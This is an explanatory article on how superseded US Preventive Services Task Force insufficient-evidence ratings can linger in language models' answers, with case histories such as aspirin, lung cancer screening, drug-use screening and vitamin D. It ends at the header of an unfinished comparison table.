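# Outdated insufficient-evidence ratings in AI training data after guideline updates

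## What an insufficient-evidence rating says

An insufficient-evidence rating means a guideline body found the evidence too weak to judge whether a medical service's benefits exceed its harms. The body neither recommends the service nor advises against it. Guideline bodies revisit these ratings, and new studies sometimes let them recommend for or against the service. A language model may have learned the older rating and may keep repeating it.

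Suppose that a healthy 72-year-old asks a chatbot whether to start taking low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. The chatbot replies that, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), the evidence is insufficient. In 2016 that reply would have been correct: in the USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016), the panel gave exactly this rating for adults aged 70 or older. It changed its position in April 2022. The USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) contains a recommendation against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older. (The advice is for people with no known cardiovascular disease and no raised risk of bleeding, and it concerns starting. Someone who has taken aspirin for years faces a different question.)

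The 2022 rating is in force, meaning it is the latest final version from the same body for the same topic and population. It supersedes the 2016 rating. The chatbot's answer is stale, meaning it presents a superseded rating as the one in force. The 72-year-old comes away thinking that nobody knows, although the panel has reached a conclusion.

### The task force

The USPSTF is an independent panel of 16 volunteers with expertise in prevention, primary care and the appraisal of evidence. The US Department of Health and Human Services convened the first panel in 1984, and the department's secretary appoints members to four-year terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* (2025), the panel deals only with screening tests, counselling and preventive medication for people who have no symptoms of the condition in question. Clinicians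 need not follow its advice, but the Affordable Care Act requires most private health plans to cover services graded A or B at no charge to the patient. The panel's November 2026 meeting was the first to take up recommendations since March 2025, and eight of the members were new, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026).

### From evidence to a letter

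The USPSTF judges how certain the evidence is before it judges how much good a service does. *Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation*, a chapter of its 2008 procedure manual, sets out the reasoning in detail.

Reviewers first gather studies on a set of key questions, which form a chain from the people who would receive the service to the health outcomes they would experience. For a screening test, the questions might be whether the test finds the disease early, whether early treatment helps, and what harm the test and the treatment do. The panel rates the evidence on each question as convincing, adequate or inadequate, and then judges how well the evidence connects across the whole chain.

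The answer to that last question is the certainty of the evidence, which is rated high, moderate or low. In the USPSTF's *Grade Definitions*, certainty means the likelihood that the panel's assessment of net benefit is correct. The 2008 manual uses the idea of a "conceptual confidence interval", the range within which the true benefit could plausibly lie. The panel judges this range rather than calculating it. Certainty is high when the range is narrow, and low when it is so wide that the panel cannot estimate the size of the benefit with any confidence. This can happen because studies are too few, too small or badly designed, contradict one another, leave out outcomes that matter to patients, or come from settings unlike ordinary primary care. A single missing link can also make certainty low, even when the evidence on the other links is good.

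The panel then rates net benefit, which is benefit minus harm when ordinary primary care practices deliver the service, as substantial, moderate, small, or zero/negative. No numerical thresholds separate these tiers. In the 2008 manual, the task force concedes that the assessment is "inherently subjective", since the panel must weigh unlike things, such as heart attacks averted against bleeds caused. The panel does not consider the price of the service when assigning the grade.

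The two judgments meet in a grid, which the USPSTF prints in its current procedure manual:

| Certainty of net benefit | Substantial | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

In the manual's grid, the bottom row, for low certainty, is a single cell labeled "Insufficient" because the panel has no estimate of net benefit to place in any column. The task force uses the letter I for this outcome and calls it an I statement. Members use the grid to reason about a grade, but they still have to vote, and a grade passes only if two thirds of the current membership approve it.

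The table below gives the meaning of each grade and the USPSTF's suggestion for practice. The last column is a count from Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*. They collected every recommendation on the task force's website as of 13 May 2025 to compare the answers of 35 language models with them.

| Grade | What the task force concludes | Suggestion for practice | Number, May 2025 |
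|---|---|---|---|
| A | It recommends the service; high certainty of substantial net benefit | Offer or provide it | 14 |
| B | It recommends the service; high certainty of moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of moderate to substantial net benefit | Offer or provide it | 40 |
| C | It recommends offering the service selectively, according to professional judgment and patient preference; at least moderate certainty of small net benefit | Offer or provide it to selected patients, depending on circumstances | 8 |
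| D | It recommends against the service; moderate or high certainty of no net benefit, or of harms that outweigh benefits | Discourage its use | 22 |
| I | Evidence is lacking, poor or conflicting, and the panel cannot determine the balance of benefits and harms | Read the clinical considerations; if offering the service, make sure patients understand the uncertainty | 58 |

I statements therefore made up 58 of 142 published recommendations, or about 41 percent. They outnumbered every other grade and slightly outnumbered A and B grades combined. Each recommendation pairs a topic with a population, and the 142 recommendations cover 90 topics. A single service can have different grades for different populations. Screening for colorectal cancer, for instance, has a B for people aged 45 to 49, an A for those aged 50 to 75 and a C above that.

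### Why an I is neither a C nor a D

In the grid, I is a row that spans every size of net benefit, so a service with an I statement could have a large benefit or could be doing harm. C and D are columns, which means the panel has estimated the net benefit and found it to be small (C) or zero or worse (D). People often misread the letters as a ladder, with A at the top and I somewhere near the bottom.

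The 2016 rating for older adults shows how wide the range can be. The USPSTF noted that heart attacks and strokes are common in people aged 70 or older, so the potential benefit of aspirin "could be substantial". It also called the potential harms significant, because the risk of bleeding in the gut rises with age. The panel could not determine whether the benefits slightly outweighed the harms, which would have meant a grade of C, or whether there was no net benefit or even a net harm, which would have meant a D.

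A D rating also requires good evidence, because the task force must be at least moderately certain that a service has no net benefit before recommending against it. That usually takes trials that tested properly for a benefit and didn't find enough of one. The grid puts "no evidence of benefit" and "evidence of no benefit" in different rows, though the phrases sound similar.

The practical advice differs accordingly. For adults aged 70 or older, the USPSTF's one-page sheet for clinicians said "No recommendation" in 2016. The matching sheet for its *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) says "Do not initiate aspirin" for everyone aged 60 or older. In *USPSTF Recommendations* (2017), Mark Ebell, a former member of the task force, warned family doctors that an I statement "is not a recommendation against providing the preventive service" and said clinicians should use their judgment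 in the context of their own practice. The task force itself doesn't consider an I to be a recommendation at all, which is why it uses the word "statement" (although counts of its recommendations, including the one above, generally include I statements).

The rule on free coverage applies only to services graded A or B, so services with an I or a D both fall outside it. A patient who knows only that the task force's grade does not entitle them to free coverage can't tell whether the service has an I or a D.

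Other systems have close equivalents. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of health research, often issues reviews that find too little evidence to say whether a treatment works. Cochrane reviews do not make recommendations. A guideline panel, such as one convened by a specialist medical society, may consider a question and make no recommendation. Many of these panels use the GRADE method, which has four levels of evidence quality, while the task force uses three levels of certainty, according to a USPSTF comparison of the two approaches. The lowest GRADE level is not directly equivalent to an I, because a GRADE panel may still issue a weak recommendation on very low-quality evidence.

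### A sentence without a date

The task force uses a standard sentence for its I statements. In the 2008 manual, the template states that "the current evidence is insufficient" to judge whether a given service does more good than harm in a given population. The same wording appears in the 2016 aspirin statement and in the task force's current definition of the grade.

"Current" here means current when the panel voted, but the sentence doesn't include the year, which appears under the page's title. The aspirin sentence was true in 2016, but a person who reads it now will take it for a description of today's evidence. The task force has since added a banner at the top of the 2016 page that marks the recommendation as out of date and points to its replacement. It left the sentence itself unchanged, so anyone who copies it without the banner gets a claim that looks up to date.

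The wording of a C grade gives a rough clue to its age, because the USPSTF has changed it repeatedly. In 1998 a C meant no recommendation "for or against routinely" providing the service. From 2007 it meant a recommendation against routine provision, and since July 2012 it has meant a recommendation to provide the service selectively. The definition of an I statement, however, has stayed the same since May 2007, when the word "current" was added. Before then the task force wrote that the evidence was insufficient "to recommend for or against" routine provision, which is close to the old wording of a C. A passage from those years that contains "for or against" could therefore belong to either grade, and readers can only tell which from the rest of the passage.

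The task force writes all its grades in the present tense, so "recommends against" gives no more indication of its date than "is insufficient" does. But an I statement is more likely to become outdated, because it describes the state of the research, which a single large trial can change. The task force expects future studies to make little difference to a conclusion of high certainty, but notes that when certainty is low, more information may allow an estimate. An I statement's age alone doesn't show that it is outdated. Many old ones are still in force because no such trial has appeared or because the panel has not yet looked again.

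### How a language model comes by its answer

A handful of terms from machine learning are needed to follow how an old rating gets from a web page into a chatbot's reply.

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the many billions of numbers that determine which word, or piece of a word, it produces next. The weights take shape mainly during pretraining, when the developer runs an enormous body of text (web pages, books, journal articles) through the model and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts how each passage continues. This leaves a blend of everything the training text contained about aspirin, old and new, rather than a separate copy of the 2016 aspirin statement with its date and banner attached.

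A model's training data contains little or nothing written after its training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in 2021 cannot have learned the final rating of April 2022. A model with a later cutoff could have learned the new rating but may still give the old one.

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as medical questions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights. It mostly shapes how the model responds, but it can also teach or reinforce particular facts, including outdated ones.

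When someone asks a trained model a question without supplying documents, the model answers closed-book, using only its weights. With retrieval, software searches the web or a chosen collection at the time of the question and adds what it finds to the model's input, so the model can use the 2022 statement in its reply to the 72-year-old. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the model still has whatever it learned from the 2016 text when it receives the newer page.

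## How a rating is reviewed, replaced or left standing

The USPSTF took six years to replace its 2016 rating of aspirin for people aged 70 or older, which is roughly how long the process takes under its own rules when nothing goes wrong. Other ratings take much longer to replace, and they stay in force until then even if the research has advanced considerably.

### From topic to final statement

Outside research organizations called Evidence-based Practice Centers review the studies for the task force. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the federal health department, pays these centers and provides the task force's staff. The steps below follow the USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 1. Overview of U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Structure*.

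1. Choice of topic. Anyone can propose a new topic or ask for an update of an old one. Once a year a workgroup ranks the candidates by the burden of the disease, the chance that new evidence would change the existing rating, and the likely effect on medical practice.
2. Work plan. Three or four members, AHRQ staff and the center's researchers settle which questions to answer and which kinds of study will count. The task force posts a short version, the research plan, for four weeks of public comment.
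3. Evidence review. The center searches the literature, judges the quality of each study and writes a draft review, which outside experts read.
4. Draft statement. The panel hears the evidence at a meeting, argues over the wording and votes on a grade.
5. Public comment. The draft statement and the draft review go online together, usually for four weeks.
6. Final statement. The center and the members revise their texts, and the whole panel votes again, usually by email. The task force then publishes the statement on its website and in a medical journal.

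Estimates of how long a review takes differ. The USPSTF's *From Topic Nomination to Clinical Practice* (2021) gives six to seven months for the research plan and about 18 more to produce a draft statement. The manual gives 9 to 15 months for the second stage and sets a target of nine months from vote to publication, apparently counting from the vote on the draft. Adding that target to the 2021 figures gives a total of nearly three years, while the Congressional Research Service estimates one to two years for the whole process.

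### A draft replaces nothing

The old rating stays in force until the USPSTF publishes the new final statement. Before then, the draft is a proposal, whatever its grade. The USPSTF votes on the draft and the final text in separate motions. A member who wants a different grade because of public comments or a new study can ask for a motion to change it.

So for some months the task force's website may show two grades for the same service, the old final one and the new draft one. The publicity doesn't help readers tell them apart, because the task force emails its subscribers (more than 60,000 of them in 2021) and alerts the press both when it posts a draft and when it posts the final version. Someone who remembers only the headline about the draft may report a rating that the panel never adopted, which is as wrong about the rating in force as an outdated answer would be.

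### How long a rating can wait

The task force aims to update each topic every five years, but a rating doesn't lapse if that deadline passes. According to the USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 2. Topic Selection, Prioritization, and Updating*, the workgroup starts to reconsider a topic about three years after publication. Members and partner organizations then give it a high, moderate or low priority for the next 12 to 18 months, and a topic that isn't selected is ranked again the following year. Because the work can take nearly three more years, even a topic selected the first time may not be updated until almost six years after publication, or about five by the manual's shorter estimates.

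A striking new study can lead to an earlier update. AHRQ regularly monitors the literature, and a medical officer fills in a form on any study that might matter, using 12 criteria. Two fit I statements especially well: whether a large study may improve certainty about net benefit, and whether the evidence could fill a gap in an indirect chain of reasoning. The workgroup discusses the study on a monthly call, and the full panel votes at its next meeting on whether to bring the update forward. If the panel votes yes, the topic moves up the queue, but the old rating stays in force through the review, draft and comment period.

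The task force reaffirms a rating by reviewing it again and reissuing it with the same grade and a new date. The USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 4. Evidence Review Development* describes a quick way of doing this for well-established services. The team looks only for evidence strong enough to overturn the existing grade, and generally searches only about 120 core clinical journals. If the team finds substantial new evidence, the workgroup decides whether the topic needs a systematic review.

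The quick route is open only to services graded A or D. To reaffirm an I statement, the panel has to do an ordinary update with a systematic review. I statements are the most common rating, so the most common rating takes a lot of work to renew, and the panel has little reason to hurry when nobody has published a relevant trial.

The task force can also drop a topic. It makes a topic inactive when technology has made the service outdated, when the service doesn't belong in primary care, when the disease burden is low, or when the subject is otherwise out of scope. It may instead refer the topic to another body, as it did when it left immunizations to the vaccine advisers of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In both cases, the website keeps listing the topic as "active" for at least five years after the original recommendation, unless the task force finds reason to change the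 label sooner. A reader may therefore see an active label on a topic that the task force has already voted to drop. Once the label changes, an accurate answer would mention that the last rating has not been replaced and that no one maintains it.

### What makes a grade change

New trials can change a rating, but the USPSTF lists several other causes. The panel may have changed its methods or the definition of a grade, revised its view of how well older or foreign studies apply to American patients, or obtained new data on a particular group. The context can also change, including how much society values an outcome. The evidence can also weaken, so a service that once had a recommendation can change to an I rating.

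An update can also change the population a rating covers. The 2016 aspirin rating was for people aged 70 or older, and its replacement applies from 60, so anyone who looks for a 2022 rating under the old age group won't find one. The task force also tries to avoid issuing a separate I statement for a subgroup when it has a grade for the whole population and no strong reason to think the subgroup differs. A broader grade can therefore replace a subgroup's I statement without any new trial in that subgroup.

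Trials rarely compare every possible starting age or testing interval, so the panel also uses computer simulations to estimate what the trials left out. Ebell and Lin (2025) argue in *Evidence Considerations for Recent USPSTF Recommendations*, published in American Family Physician, that the panel has come to rely too heavily on these simulations and that some recommendations have changed with no apparent new evidence. Kenneth Lin, like Ebell, has firsthand experience of the process. He supported the panel as a medical officer at AHRQ.

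Ebell and Lin's clearest case is breast cancer. In 2024 the task force gave a B rating to routine mammography from age 40, where it had previously advised women in their forties to decide individually. They point out that no new randomized trial had tested the starting age and that the modeling results had hardly changed. On colorectal cancer, a simulation for the 2021 recommendation projected 27 deaths averted for every 1,000 people who have a colonoscopy every ten years between 50 and 74. A trial published later found, on its most favorable analysis, 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 people after ten years. The comparison is rough, since the model covers repeated colonoscopies over decades and the trial reports a single decade. Ebell and Lin acknowledge the difference in timescale but doubt that it could fully explain the eighteenfold gap.

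The task force's own rules provide part of an answer to the critics. The critics give health equity as the panel's reason for the mammography change, and the manual allows a grade to change because values or context have changed. It also calls for a strong rationale drawn directly from the grading process, which leaves room to argue about this case. The critics' complaint about anxiety screening is harder to answer this way. The panel gave the screening a B in 2023 because the questionnaires are accurate and treatment works, although two trials of the screening itself, with 918 patients in total, had found no benefit. This dispute is about how to weigh evidence the panel already had, and the critics seem to have the stronger case, at least by the panel's usual preference for direct evidence.

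Only a later final statement from the task force establishes whether a rating has changed. The research literature is a poor guide, because a grade can change without a new trial and a large new trial can leave a recommendation as it was. For example, a Dutch study found that people at high risk of lung cancer could safely go longer between scans, but a year later the task force again recommended scanning them annually.

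### Letters that changed their meaning

Even two final statements with the same letter grade may disagree, because the letters' meanings have changed. The USPSTF's *Task Force Ratings*, an appendix to the 1996 *Guide to Clinical Preventive Services*, uses a scale from A to E, with no I. The grade for insufficient evidence was C, which covered services that nobody had studied properly and services on which good studies conflicted. C also covered services whose proven benefits were offset by important harms.

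The third U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), whose members took office in 1998, separated services with insufficient evidence from those whose benefits and harms were closely balanced. Around 2001 it gave the first group a new rating, I, which appears in the USPSTF's *Standard Recommendation Language*, and kept C for the second, though it later redefined C twice more.

| Period | Meaning of C | Meaning of I |
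|---|---|---|
| 1996 guide | Insufficient evidence to recommend for or against | Not a grade |
| Third task force, until May 2007 | No recommendation; benefits and harms too closely balanced | Insufficient evidence to recommend for or against routine use |
| May 2007 to July 2012 | Recommends against routine use | Current evidence insufficient to assess benefits and harms |
| After July 2012 | Recommends offering the service selectively | Same as from May 2007 |

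A note that contains only "USPSTF grade C" could therefore mean any of four things. If a service had a C in 1996 and an I in 2003, the panel may not have changed its mind.

The 1996 guide is also easy to misread because it prints the type of evidence next to each grade in Roman numerals. There, "I" means at least one properly randomized trial, the strongest kind of evidence. The entry for mammograms in women aged 40 to 49 has an I for the type of evidence and a C for the grade, which at the time meant insufficient evidence. A reader using today's definitions could mistake the I for an insufficient-evidence rating and the C for advice to offer mammograms selectively.

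The wording of a recommendation is no more reliable a guide to its meaning than the letter grade. "Recommends against routinely" providing a service meant a D before May 2007, then a C until 2012. The USPSTF's page of past definitions makes this harder to check, because its 2007 entry for C gives a softer interim text, marked as under revision, instead of the original. Each set of definitions applies to recommendations *voted on* after the change. Months usually pass between vote and publication, so a statement published in late 2012 may still use the older meaning.

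### The interruption of 2025 and 2026

The panel normally meets in March, July and November. After March 2025, four regular dates passed before it next met to take up recommendations, on 19 and 20 November 2026. The health department abruptly canceled the July 2025 meeting, according to Reuters' *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee* (2026). A government shutdown prevented the November one. The department then postponed the March 2026 meeting, and Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS seeks to remake preventive services task force* (2026) notes that the department never explained the July cancellation or the March postponement.

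The terms of five of the task force's 16 members ended on 1 January 2026 with no replacements, Aaron Carroll of the research organization AcademyHealth said in *The task force that shapes Americans’ preventive care has not met* (Howard and Luhby, 2026). In May the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed two of the panel's leaders, and in September he named eight new members.

A former chair told Howard and Luhby that the task force usually releases 20 to 25 guidelines a year but released only about five in 2025. Covering all of its roughly 90 topics would take about four years at the usual rate and 18 at the 2025 rate. Early updates were also blocked, because they depend on a vote at the task force's next meeting.

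In November 2026 the members took up three drafts that the previous panel had put out for comment, on cervical cancer screening, unhealthy alcohol use and perinatal depression. They did not take up a draft on vitamin D and calcium that had been waiting since 2024. AcademyHealth describes a dispute over the cervical cancer draft, which some members said health department officials had edited, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. Members asked whether it could go back for public comment and were told that the changes were editorial. On the second day three invited experts argued for wider screening, but no systematic review accompanied their talks, and such talks do not change a rating.

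Most of the 58 I statements on the task force's website in May 2025 are therefore probably still in force, including some well over five years old. A model that repeats a ten-year-old I statement may be correct.

### Another body's update

Cervical cancer screening also shows why it matters who issued a rating. In self-sampling, a woman collects her own test sample instead of having a clinician do it. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), another agency in the same federal department, endorsed this method in its own women's health guidelines while the task force's recommendation was still a draft. Two former leaders of the task force say the administration stopped them from releasing a recommendation in favor of self-sampling, according to HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force* (2026).

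HRSA's guideline replaced only HRSA's earlier guideline. The task force's previous final statement on cervical screening stayed in force, because only the task force can supersede it. The two bodies are easy to confuse because, according to the task force, insurers must pay in full for services recommended in HRSA's guidelines for women, as they must for services the task force grades A or B. A chatbot that tells a woman "the task force now recommends self-sampling" because of HRSA's decision is attributing the recommendation to the wrong body. If it tells her that no federal body endorses self-sampling, because the task force's final statement doesn't, she may not find out about a test that her insurer has to cover.

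## Ratings that changed, and what a reader of the old version gets wrong

The harm from an outdated answer depends on how the rating changed. Someone who learned an old I statement may skip a test that the task force now recommends, or start a drug that it now advises against. Someone who learned an old B or D repeats a firm recommendation that the task force has since withdrawn. Often, though, the rating hasn't changed and only the date is wrong.

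### Lung cancer scans

In 2004 the task force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening symptom-free people for lung cancer with chest X-ray, a test of coughed-up mucus or low-dose CT. Low-dose CT builds a detailed picture of the lungs from many X-ray images and can find tumors while they are small, but no large randomized trial had yet shown that finding them early saved lives.

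Two trials changed that. In the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), American researchers screened 53,454 current and former heavy smokers once a year for three years, half with low-dose CT and half with chest X-ray. They reported in 2011 that the CT group had 20 percent fewer deaths from lung cancer, and in 2013 the task force gave CT screening a B. The NELSON trial, in the Netherlands and Belgium, compared CT with no screening in nearly 15,800 participants. Its researchers reported in 2020 that men in the CT group had 24 percent fewer lung cancer deaths over ten years.

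By then reviewers had seven randomized trials with 86,486 participants, according to HealthDay's *USPSTF expands eligibility for annual lung cancer screening* (2021). The American Academy of Family Physicians notes that only NLST and NELSON were large enough to give a reliable answer. Its account of the review also lists the harms of screening: false alarms that lead to needless procedures, detection of tumors that would never have caused trouble, and, in rare cases, cancers caused by the radiation.

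USPSTF's *Lung Cancer* (2021), the current statement, recommends a yearly scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have a 20 pack-year smoking history and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. (A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for one year.) The 2013 version started at age 55 and required 30 pack-years, according to Applied Radiology's *New Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines from USPSTF*. Health Imaging (2021) estimated that the new criteria made about 14.5 million Americans eligible, 81 percent more than before, which works out to roughly 6.5 million more people. Healio (2021) reports that the eligible group now includes relatively more Black people and women.

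A chatbot working from the 2004 text would tell a 60-year-old lifelong smoker that the evidence is insufficient. He might then go without a scan that lowers his chance of dying of lung cancer and that most private plans must cover at no charge. A chatbot working from the 2013 text would get the B rating right but wrongly tell a 52-year-old with 25 pack-years that she doesn't qualify. A chatbot could also overcorrect by telling someone who never smoked that the task force recommends lung cancer screening, when the B rating applies only to people with a qualifying smoking history.

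### Aspirin after 70

The 2016 insufficient-evidence rating meant that aspirin could have anything from a real benefit to a net harm for people aged 70 or older. The ASPREE trial (Aspirin in Reducing Events in the Elderly) did the most to resolve that uncertainty. Researchers in Australia and the United States gave 19,114 healthy older people either 100 milligrams of aspirin a day or a placebo and followed them for a median of 4.7 years.

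In results reported in 2018, the aspirin group had 10.7 cardiovascular events per 1,000 people per year and the placebo group had 11.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. Major bleeding was more common on aspirin, with 8.6 cases per 1,000 people per year against 6.2 on placebo. If 1,000 people like those in the trial took aspirin for five years, about 12 of them would have a major bleed that they would otherwise have avoided, and the trial gives no good reason to expect fewer heart attacks and strokes in the group.

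The D rating came in April 2022, three and a half years after those results. During that time, anyone who repeated the I statement gave the current rating correctly but was out of date on the evidence. ASPREE can't be the only basis for the new cutoff of 60, because all its participants were 65 or older.

A cautious 72-year-old who hears the 2016 sentence today could reasonably think that a cheap daily pill is worth trying. Acting on that mistake would raise their risk of serious bleeding.

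Other age groups moved in the same update, and in different ways.

| Age | 2016 rating | 2022 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | I | None |
| 40 to 49 | I | C, if the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10 percent |
| 50 to 59 | B, at the same level of risk | C, at the same level of risk |
| 60 to 69 | C, at the same level of risk | D |
| 70 or older | I | D |

So the old page misleads a 55-year-old in the opposite direction. It recommends aspirin, and that recommendation came with a right to free coverage, but the task force has since reduced it to a case-by-case decision. The 2016 statement also listed protection against colorectal cancer as a benefit of aspirin. Ebell told family doctors in 2017 that this benefit appeared only after ten or more years of use. The 2022 statement no longer relies on this benefit, as its shorter title suggests.

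### Questions about drug use

In 2008 the task force issued an I statement on screening adolescents, adults and pregnant women for illicit drug use. In 2020 it gave screening a B for adults aged 18 or older and kept the I for adolescents, according to the table of I statements in the National Academies' *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* (2022). Screening here means asking questions, not testing urine, and the B applies where a clinic can offer treatment or refer people for it.

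The panel made this change without a trial like the NLST. It inferred that screening helps because questionnaires identify people who use drugs and treatment helps people who seek it. A former medical officer at AHRQ objected in *Clinical prevention shorthand* (2022) that no trial had shown drug use screening to improve outcomes that matter to patients, and suspected that the B came from new panel members rather than new evidence. The objection has merit, because people who answer a questionnaire at a checkup may respond to treatment differently from people who asked for it. But it concerns whether the panel should have given a B, and a chatbot reporting the current rating still has to report a B.

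The 2008 sentence is now wrong for a 30-year-old but still right for a 15-year-old, and a reader who has only that sentence can't tell which rating changed. Because of the error, the adult misses a conversation about treatment that insurance would have covered. The adolescent's rating is correct, but the date given for it is 12 years too old.

A reader who knows only the 2020 news may make the reverse mistake and tell parents that the task force recommends screening their teenager. That could do some damage. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lists the studies that each I statement still needs in *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*. In the December 2020 copy, one item under adolescent drug screening is the harm that follows when a positive result leads to punishment.

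The task force changed "illicit drug use" to "unhealthy drug use" in the name of the screening topic, so a search under the old name may miss the new statement. It kept "illicit drug use" in the name of a different 2020 statement, which rated counseling to prevent drug use among children, adolescents and young adults I. For a 20-year-old, screening is therefore rated B and preventive counseling is rated I, both in 2020.

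### Iron in pregnancy

Ratings can also change from a recommendation to insufficient evidence. In 2006 the task force gave a B to routine screening for iron deficiency anemia in pregnant women. It changed the rating to an I in 2015 and issued an I again in 2024, when the rating also covered screening for iron deficiency without anemia. Routine iron supplements during pregnancy had an I in all three years.

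The blood test works well enough, and iron pills do raise blood counts, but it is unclear how much this helps the mother and baby. NIH calls for studies on whether better blood values matter clinically and whether supplements reduce premature births, low birth weight, and deaths around the time of birth. It wants trials in places similar to the United States in diet, income, and rates of blood-borne parasites, because results from places where severe anemia and malaria are common may not apply.

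An answer based on the 2006 version wrongly tells a pregnant woman that the task force recommends the test, and implies that her plan must cover it because of a B rating that no longer exists. The medical harm is probably small. Other organizations often recommend services that the task force rates I, according to the MDedge medical news article *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar*, and her obstetrician may well order the test anyway. But the answer misinforms her about how much is known about the test's value.

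A search for outdated I statements would miss cases like this one, where the I statement is current and the older rating was a confident grade. A model trained to treat "insufficient evidence" as a sign of age would mistake the current rating for the outdated one.

### Scoliosis and prostate cancer

In 2004, the task force recommended against screening adolescents for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. In 2018, it changed the rating to an I for ages 10 to 18. According to MDedge's *2019 USPSTF update*, the task force still had no direct evidence that screening helps. But after reanalyzing the harms of treatment and adopting a new framework for weighing the evidence, it could no longer say that harms outweighed benefits.

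The old D rating may have been poorly supported. According to *No Recommendation Is (at Least Presently) the Best Recommendation*, an appraisal of scoliosis screening guidelines, the 2004 statement relied on a brief, low-quality synthesis of the evidence, while the 2018 update relied on a high-quality one. The evidence for braces had also improved. In a study of 242 adolescents published in 2013, the curve was still below the usual threshold for surgery at the end of growth in 72 percent of those who wore a brace and 48 percent of those who didn't. But NIH still lists as an open question whether screening prevents back pain, breathing trouble or disability in adulthood.

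A pediatrician who relies on the 2004 version will say that the task force advises against the check, and may drop it for that reason. The task force has since withdrawn that advice and now makes no recommendation either way. Nobody knows whether children are worse off without the check, and a parent who asks deserves to be told that.

In 2012 the task force changed its rating for prostate cancer screening from I to D, recommending against the PSA blood test. In 2018 it changed the grade to C for men aged 55 to 69 and kept the D for men of 70 or older. In explaining the C, MDedge reports that screening 1,000 men may prevent 1.3 deaths from prostate cancer over 13 years, while surgery to remove the prostate leaves about a fifth of patients incontinent and two thirds with erectile dysfunction.

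A 60-year-old man could thus hear three different answers, each correct in its year. He could even get a superseded answer from an official source. An NIH infographic on successes in prevention research, which cites an article from October 2021, gives "D (2012)" as the new grade for prostate cancer screening. That is accurate as history, but as guidance for a man of 60 it had been out of date for three years.

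### Vitamin D deficiency

In 2014, the task force issued an I statement on screening symptom-free adults for vitamin D deficiency. It then commissioned a new systematic review and reaffirmed the rating in April 2021, so only the date changed. Krist, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *Screening for Vitamin D Deficiency in Adults*, explain that evidence of benefit was still lacking. Part of the difficulty is that experts don't agree on the blood level at which a deficiency begins.

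A person who quotes the 2014 statement gives the correct rating with the wrong date. No patient gets the wrong test or treatment as a result, but the date affects how much weight a listener gives the answer. Someone who hears 2014 may suspect that the matter has been settled since, whereas the 2021 date shows that the panel looked again and still couldn't decide.

Official lists also use outdated wording in the same harmless way. NIH's December 2020 list correctly rated the evidence on routine screening for lead, iron deficiency and lipid disorders in children as insufficient, but it used the pre-2007 wording, insufficient "to recommend for or against" screening. The task force's 2019 statement on lead in children used the newer wording, as the National Academies table confirms.

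A loose paraphrase can mislead readers more than an old date can. Martin (2026), in *Vitamin D Supplementation in Community-Dwelling Adults*, writes that routine screening for vitamin D deficiency "is not recommended in the general population". That is compatible with an I rating, but many readers will take it as advice against the test. A chatbot that attributes such advice to the task force misreports an I as a D, even though the rating hasn't changed.

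### Vitamin D and calcium against fractures

The task force has drafted a change to its rating on this question. In 2018, it recommended against daily supplements of up to 400 international units of vitamin D with up to 1,000 milligrams of calcium for postmenopausal women living at home. It found the evidence insufficient for higher doses in those women and for any dose in men and premenopausal women.

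On 17 December 2024, the USPSTF published a draft recommendation proposing a D grade for vitamin D, with or without calcium, to prevent fractures in postmenopausal women and in men aged 60 or older (*Task Force Issues Draft Recommendation Statement on Vitamin D and Calcium*, 2024). The supporting review covered 20 randomized trials, according to Gotkine's *USPSTF Recommends Against Vitamin D Supplementation for Fracture, Fall Prevention* (2024). That headline omits the word "draft", but the article includes it.

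Newer research supports the same conclusion. HealthDay's *Calcium, Vitamin D, Combo Supplements Do Little to Prevent Fracture, Falls* (2026) describes a May 2026 review in *The BMJ* that pooled 69 trials with 153,902 participants. The review found that vitamin D, calcium or the two together had little or no effect on fractures. People who took vitamin D alone had the same fracture risk as those who didn't. With calcium, the risk was about 9 percent lower, which the reviewers considered too little to justify routine use.

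The 2018 ratings are still in force, so a chatbot that says "insufficient evidence" about high doses for a 68-year-old woman is correct. If it says the task force recommends against them, it misstates the current rating, though that advice may prove right. The most useful answer gives the 2018 rating and says that a D has been proposed. If the panel adopts the D, anyone still repeating the I will be encouraging people to buy supplements that don't prevent fractures and that slightly raise the risk of kidney stones. In its public comment on the draft, the National Center for Health Research cited an 11 percent increase in that risk.

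Readers are likely to misapply the proposed D for fractures, which does not cover men under 60 or premenopausal women. The 2018 version gives those groups an I. Readers are also likely to confuse the fracture ratings with the task force's ratings of vitamin D for several other purposes. MDedge reports that in 2018 the task force also reversed a 2012 recommendation and advised against vitamin D for preventing falls in people 65 or older. So "the task force on vitamin D" could mean an I for screening, a D for falls, or a mixture for fractures. None of these ratings concerns ordinary nutrition, for which Martin gives a daily intake of 600 international units up to age 70 and 800 after that.

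### The errors compared

The table sets the histories side by side, with the ratings in force in November 2026.

| Service and group | Older version | In force | What relying on the older version costs |
|---|---|---|---|
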